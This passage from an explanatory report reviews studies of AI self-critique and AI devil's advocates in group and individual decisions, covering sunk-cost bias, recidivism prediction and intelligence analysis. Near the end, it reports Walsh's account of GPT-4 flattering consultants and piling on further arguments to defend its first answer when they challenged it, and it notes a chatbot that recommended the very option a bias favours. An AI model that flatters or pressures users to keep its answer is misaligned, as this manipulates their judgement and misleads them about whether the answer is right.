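The intervention caused the improvement, but it changed more than the number of viewpoints. The model also checked its results nearly six more times per puzzle and went back to try another approach more often. Surprise may work much as "Wait" does, by prompting another attempt without adding a second perspective. Kim and colleagues estimate that most of the gain did not come through the four problem-solving habits they measured, but that part of the gain could have come from anything they did not measure. Number puzzles also suit repeated attempts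 unusually well, because the model can check each one with simple arithmetic.

In another experiment, they trained two copies of a small Qwen model on correct solutions to the same problems, written for one copy as a dialogue between personas and for the other in a single voice. Both copies then practised number puzzles with rewards for right answers. After 40 steps, the dialogue copy solved about 38 percent and the single-voice copy 28 percent. With a small Llama model, the figures after 150 steps were 40 and 18 percent.

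The form of the solutions mattered, but the dialogues may also have contained more mistakes and corrections, which Tsui found valuable in training. A Qwen model that had seen neither kind of solution eventually caught up with the copy trained on dialogues, and it began to question and contradict itself during practice though it wasn't rewarded for doing so.

Kim and colleagues changed a model's internal activity in one experiment and its training in the other, so neither experiment tested a perspective prompt. If reasoning models already question their own work, telling them to act as a sceptic may add little, though it could still direct their attention to a particular assumption.

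### The limits of the critic's judgement

A model can check the solution to a number puzzle, but a critic often has to judge ideas that nobody can check yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this kind of judgement on proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and whose raters felt confident.

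The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the same proposal as the researchers in 60 percent of pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers. Most models did about as well as chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are strong at other tasks. Because there were so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way. The test measures agreement with experts, who may share errors. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which was better.

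The last step of self-critique, choosing which version to keep, needs the same sort of judgement. In the earlier example, the review changed 11 answers, of which 6 improved and 5 got worse. If a judge picks the better version with probability j, then

net gain = 6j − 5(1 − j) = 11j − 5

If a judge chooses which of the 11 changes to accept and is right 60 percent of the time, the average gain is 1.6 answers, hardly better than the gain of 1 from accepting every revision. A judge who is right 77 percent of the time gains about 3.5, and a perfect judge gains 6. These figures only illustrate the effect of judgement, since a model's success rate on research proposals may be very different from its rate on border assessments.

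Choosing between a draft and its revision may be especially hard for a model. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69 percent of 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions. But Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how closely each one addressed it. A draft and its revision always answer the same question, so a model might prefer a revision that sticks more closely to the user's wording even if the draft had the better explanation.

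## AI devil's advocates in human decisions

As in self-critique, an AI critic's objections improve accuracy only if they correct more mistakes than they cause. People may ignore a valid objection or change a correct decision because of a mistaken one. In some experiments, AI critics and questioners made people less likely to follow bad advice, but one of them also made people reject good advice. Gains in accuracy have been small or absent.

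### Four AI critics in group discussions

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), Chiang, Lu and colleagues had online groups of three predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Members first judged each case alone, using eight facts such as the defendant's age and previous crimes. They then saw the prediction of an AI model called RiskComp, discussed the case by text and made their final predictions. The majority prediction became the group's decision.

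The researchers had given RiskComp a hidden weakness by excluding Black defendants with fewer than ten previous adult crimes from its training data. It was correct for 37.5 percent of these defendants in the experiment, compared with 62.5 percent of the others. Participants had practised only on cases that resembled the training data, so they could not have discovered the weakness beforehand.

GPT-3.5 played the devil's advocate. It challenged either RiskComp's prediction or the group's initial majority, and it either posted three short criticisms at the start or took part throughout. The interactive version went through these steps whenever someone posted a message:

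1. Decide whether the message contains an argument about the case.
2. If so, decide whether the argument supports the position under challenge.
3. If it does, write one or two sentences questioning the reasoning.

In all, 350 people in 120 groups finished the experiment, each group judging eight defendants.

| Devil's advocate | Groups | Result compared with no advocate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | – |
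| Challenges RiskComp at the start | 28 | Follows correct predictions slightly more often (p = 0.062) |
| Challenges RiskComp throughout | 28 | More accurate (p = 0.047) |
| Challenges the majority at the start | 23 | No significant effect |
| Challenges the majority throughout | 17 | No significant effect |

The gain in accuracy was 0.135 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269), or at most about 7 percentage points, because each prediction was either right or wrong. The researchers compared four advocates with the same control groups, and the gain's p-value of 0.047 would miss the usual threshold of 0.0125 for four comparisons. The result is promising but could easily be due to chance.

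The gain came mainly from defendants like those in RiskComp's training data. No advocate significantly reduced how often groups followed RiskComp when it was wrong, even for the defendants whose outcomes RiskComp predicted least accurately. One likely reason is that GPT-3.5 was given RiskComp's prediction but no information about its training, so it could question a prediction but couldn't warn the group that RiskComp hadn't been trained on similar cases. An AI critic of a forecast about the border crisis would have the same problem if it wasn't given the information that the forecasting model had no data on winter deployments.

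The most accurate groups, whose members had argued with the interactive critic of RiskComp, rated their own performance lowest, at 4.11 out of 5, compared with 4.42 in groups whose critic spoke only at the start. They also rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.82, compared with 4.41 among people without a critic. Chiang and colleagues suspect that the constant argument caused discomfort.

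Participants did see the interactive critics as more collaborative and of higher quality than the others. Some lost patience when a critic repeated itself, and one group said "Let the devil dance by its own" and decided to ignore it.

### Groups with unequal power

An AI critic might also help by making it easier for a junior member to disagree. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 48 Koreans in 12 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The researchers told the juniors that they would earn less than the seniors, who would decide whether the juniors deserved a bonus. They also gave the seniors reasons to prefer a stable choice and the juniors reasons to prefer an ambitious one.

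Each group chose an employee to promote and a company to work with, and had an AI devil's advocate for only one of the two decisions. The advocate ran on GPT-4o and posted a counterargument about every eight messages. Participants then rated their experience out of seven.

| Average rating | Juniors, no AI | Juniors, with AI | Seniors, no AI | Seniors, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 3.67 | 4.08 | 5.94 | 6.17 |
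| Satisfaction with the process | 3.92 | 4.68 | 5.50 | 5.84 |
| Satisfaction with the decision | 4.08 | 4.96 | 5.72 | 6.19 |

Both kinds of satisfaction rose significantly for juniors and seniors, but psychological safety, roughly the feeling that one can speak without being punished, did not rise significantly for either group.

The evidence that juniors found it easier to speak up comes from interviews. One junior said of the AI's objections, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another felt the AI had given minority opinions a little more power. A senior, however, found the objections useful at first but increasingly ignored them. Lee and colleagues do not report how often juniors voiced disagreement with and without the AI.

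The experiment also cannot show whether the groups chose better, because the tasks had no correct answer and group members rated their own decisions. Chiang and colleagues' most accurate groups had the lowest opinion of their own performance, so higher satisfaction is weak evidence of a better decision.

### Whether people discount an AI objector

People might discount an AI told to object, just as they discount an appointed human advocate, because they know either would have argued the other side if asked. Chiang and colleagues hoped to avoid this by having a language model present "genuine opposing viewpoints", but their prompts told the model which side to take, much as an experimenter instructs a human advocate.

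Challenging the majority had no significant effect. People may have discounted the critic, but GPT-3.5's arguments may also have been weak, and with only 17 and 23 groups the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The researchers suggest that the critic argued unconvincingly or made people less confident and less willing to talk.

Neither Chiang and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues compared identical objections from different sources. A direct test could use Nemeth's method and give every group the same script, attributed to a person who believes it, a person told to object, or an AI told to object. A fourth version could come from an AI that had chosen its own answer before learning what the group thought. If listeners discount objections because someone requested them, that AI should influence them more than the one told to object.

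How people receive an AI also depends on what it knows. Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, gave 215 people in 81 teams a hidden-profile problem, in which the clues are split among team members. Teams with an AI member that held all the clues made more accurate decisions than teams without AI. When the AI held only some of the clues, teams did no better than those without it, and the researchers observed more mistrust. The AI was a teammate rather than an assigned objector, but the result suggests useful information may matter more than the role.

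### A chatbot and four biases

The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research organisation, tested whether a chatbot protects individuals from well-known biases. In BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), 3,793 British and American adults answered a series of short problems. One group had no chatbot, a second could open one, and a third had to send it at least one message before answering. The fourth also had to send a message, but to a "reflective" chatbot instructed to ask questions instead of giving answers. The instructions suggested asking, for example, how the problem would look from another person's point of view, a kind of perspective prompt aimed at the user.

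All the chatbots ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives the approximate size of each bias, so a smaller number is better.

| Bias | How BIT measured it | No chatbot | Required chatbot | Reflective chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Extra share keeping a worse meeting room after paying £300 for it instead of £30 | 29 points | 16 points | 24 points |
| Outcome bias | Extra share switching to a less reliable route after one bad journey | 32 points | 10 points | 25 points |
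| Anchoring | Change in the median estimate of daily US births after seeing 50,000 instead of 100 | 24,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Decoy effect | Fall in the share choosing a cheap subscription after a clearly inferior option appears | 10 points | 30 points | 17 points |

The required chatbot significantly reduced the first three biases and increased the fourth. The optional chatbot generally had smaller effects in the same directions. The reflective chatbot did not significantly change any of the four, although it made answers to two versions of a moral dilemma more consistent.

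For sunk costs, the required chatbot gave a sound argument that the better room was still better whatever the person had already spent. For anchoring, it probably just supplied the missing fact. The correct number of births is about 9,900 a day. Among people who had first seen the number 100, the median estimate was about 600 without a chatbot, 8,800 with the required chatbot, and 300 with the reflective chatbot, whose questions couldn't give people a number they didn't know.

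A chatbot can identify a bias and still encourage it. BIT's own tests of the decoy effect used a print-only magazine subscription that cost as much as print and online access together. The chatbot correctly explained that this option pushes people towards the combined subscription, then recommended the combined subscription as the most logical choice. A user could easily take the explanation as a sign that the recommendation was free of the bias.

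Many people gave up when they had to use a chatbot. About 94 percent of those without one finished, compared with 70 percent of those with the required chatbot and 65 percent of those with the reflective one. BIT calculated that, in the worst case, these dropouts could account for some of the effects or even reverse them. The benefits also did not last. People who had used a chatbot did no better on similar sunk-cost and decoy problems when they later worked without one.

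### Examining the user's own reasoning

Most AI critics attack a conclusion, but a blind spot often lies in the reasons behind it. Tian, Amin and Yin (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, built a system that looks for gaps in a person's reasons. Participants judged whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price, chose the features that had led them to their answer, and gave their confidence. The system then calculated how much each feature they had left out would matter:

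change = P(answer | chosen features and omitted feature) − P(answer | chosen features)

Suppose someone predicts a high price because of a house's size and condition. The AI model estimates a 67 percent probability of a high price from those features alone, and 78 percent when told that the house has three bedrooms. This 11-point change exceeds the system's 4-point threshold, so the system prompts the person to say how considering the bedrooms would alter their confidence. It shows its own figure and one from past sales only after the person answers. It uses similar calculations to raise questions about features that weaken the person's case and to present the best case for a different answer.

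The researchers randomly assigned 402 people to work alone, receive a recommendation with an explanation, see evidence for and against every answer, or use the questioning system. The AI model was right in 80 percent of the cases. When it was wrong, the recommendation group gave the same wrong answer 67 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the questioning group. But when it was right, the recommendation group gave a different answer 20 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the questioning group.

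Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI model is right. If it is right with probability a, questioning lowers agreement with wrong answers by w and agreement with right answers by r, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)w − ar

This assumes that everyone who avoids the AI model's wrong answer finds the right one. With the study's figures, the change in accuracy is 0.2 × 0.127 − 0.8 × 0.079, a loss of about 4 percentage points. If w and r stayed the same, questioning would raise accuracy only if the AI model were right less than about 62 percent of the time. In the experiment, accuracy with the questioning system did not differ significantly from accuracy in any other group, while participants given either plain recommendations or evidence for and against each answer were more accurate than those working alone.

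The questioning system also took more effort, and 75 of the 102 users who gave a valid answer said they would prefer plain recommendations. Some complained that the system gave them too much information or made them doubt themselves. It reduced agreement with wrong answers mainly among people who knew the housing market, were very familiar with AI or had a degree. These subgroup results are less certain than the main one, but they suggest that trained analysts might benefit more than the average participant.

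An AI that presents evidence for and against each answer without recommending one resembles an ACH matrix. This approach succeeded in Tian and colleagues' experiment, but *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found that a similar system did not improve decisions compared with no AI or with other kinds of AI support. People also took longer with it than with no AI or with a recommendation alone.

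*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI that makes recommendations with one that extends the user's own reasoning. In a simulated market, 21 people adjusted a portfolio of investment funds for a cautious investor, using both assistants in random order. RecommendAI suggested funds to buy or sell, while ExtendAI asked for a written plan and inserted comments about risks and gaps.

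| Measure | RecommendAI | ExtendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the task | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Average number of countries added to the portfolio | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| People who said it gave them new insights | 67% | 52% |
| People confident in their decision | 86% | 67% |
| People satisfied after seeing the results | 43% | 67% |

ExtendAI led to a slightly better spread of investments across countries, while RecommendAI did slightly better across industries. The researchers did not test whether any difference could be due to chance, and the sample is too small to say which assistant leads to better decisions.

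The difference in new insights still matters for coverage. An assistant that comments on a user's plan may find weaknesses in the existing options without suggesting others. The researchers partly built this limit into ExtendAI by telling it to avoid recommending particular funds. In the border crisis, such an assistant might improve an analyst's case for coercion without ever mentioning internal policing. Asking it separately for missing explanations would avoid this limit.

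### Explanations that persuade without being right

A language model can write a fluent case for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied how AI-written explanations affect evaluators in a real competition for health projects. The 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, decided which of 48 entries should advance to the next round. They worked without AI, with GPT-4's recommendations alone, or with its recommendations and written explanations.

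Evaluators with either kind of AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry. Explanations made no significant difference on factual criteria, but on criteria that called for personal judgement, people followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with an explanation, and experts were as susceptible as everyone else.

The entries had no correct scores, so the experiment cannot show that the explanations led people into error. But GPT-4 produced its explanations in the same way as its verdicts, by continuing text, and they were not records of how it had reached those verdicts. An explanation of this kind should change a reader's mind only if a right recommendation is more likely to come with a convincing one:

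odds that the recommendation is right, given a convincing explanation = prior odds × P(convincing explanation | right) ÷ P(convincing explanation | wrong)

Suppose a recommendation has a 60 percent chance of being right, and the model writes a convincing explanation for 95 percent of its right recommendations and 90 percent of its wrong ones. A convincing explanation then raises the chance only to about 61 percent. An explanation is much more useful if it cites a fact the reader can check.

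Evaluators who examined the AI's advice more closely may have been harder to sway. When the AI recommended rejection on factual grounds, those who clicked on its advice more often were more likely to overrule it, especially if the advice included an explanation. This is only a correlation, and evaluators who already disagreed may have clicked more to find reasons.

In a later version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane and colleagues warn that explanations may increase the rejection of promising but unconventional entries. An analyst could likewise dismiss an unusual hypothesis about a troop movement after reading a polished paragraph on why it is implausible.

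Arguing with the model may not expose a weak explanation. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users — and how to fight back* describes a study of 72 consultants who used GPT-4 to choose which of a fictional company's clothing brands to invest in. The researchers examined 4,339 prompts, many of which asked GPT-4 to justify or clarify its suggestions. It often responded by adding statistics to support its first answer and, if the consultants persisted, by apologizing, flattering them and arguing further for the same conclusion.

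The study had no comparison group, and Walsh does not report how often GPT-4 persuaded someone to drop a correct objection. GPT-4's resistance to challenges also contrasts with the self-critique experiments, in which models often abandoned correct answers when told to look for problems. A model's reaction to a challenge is therefore a poor guide to whether its answer is right. The researchers recommend checking facts outside the conversation and having separate AI systems criticise the output, but with the second remedy users would still have to decide which AI to believe.

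### Advice for intelligence analysts

In a June 2026 essay in *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal, Pfaff raises similar concerns about intelligence analysts. Pfaff argues that AI-written assessments sound authoritative and that an analyst short of time may accept them uncritically. Because the AI can also influence how an analyst frames a question, checking the final report may come too late. For example, an analyst who asks a model whether the neighbour is preparing an invasion or bluffing has already left out a third possibility, internal policing, and may get a well-argued case for each option when neither is correct.

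Pfaff's advice to keep human dissent and use several AI models is based on argument rather than a trial. Experiments support human dissent more strongly than the use of several models, which often make the same mistakes. The evidence for dissent is stronger when the dissenter believes the objection.

Pfaff also wants analysts to mark which parts of a report came from AI and describe the prompts behind them. Readers could then see whether a model raised an objection unprompted or because it was instructed to disagree. Pfaff further proposes that agencies keep logs and review when AI-derived judgements led to mistakes. If the logs also recorded each analyst's view before and after reading the AI's objection, agencies could count how many judgements the objections corrected and how many they made worse.
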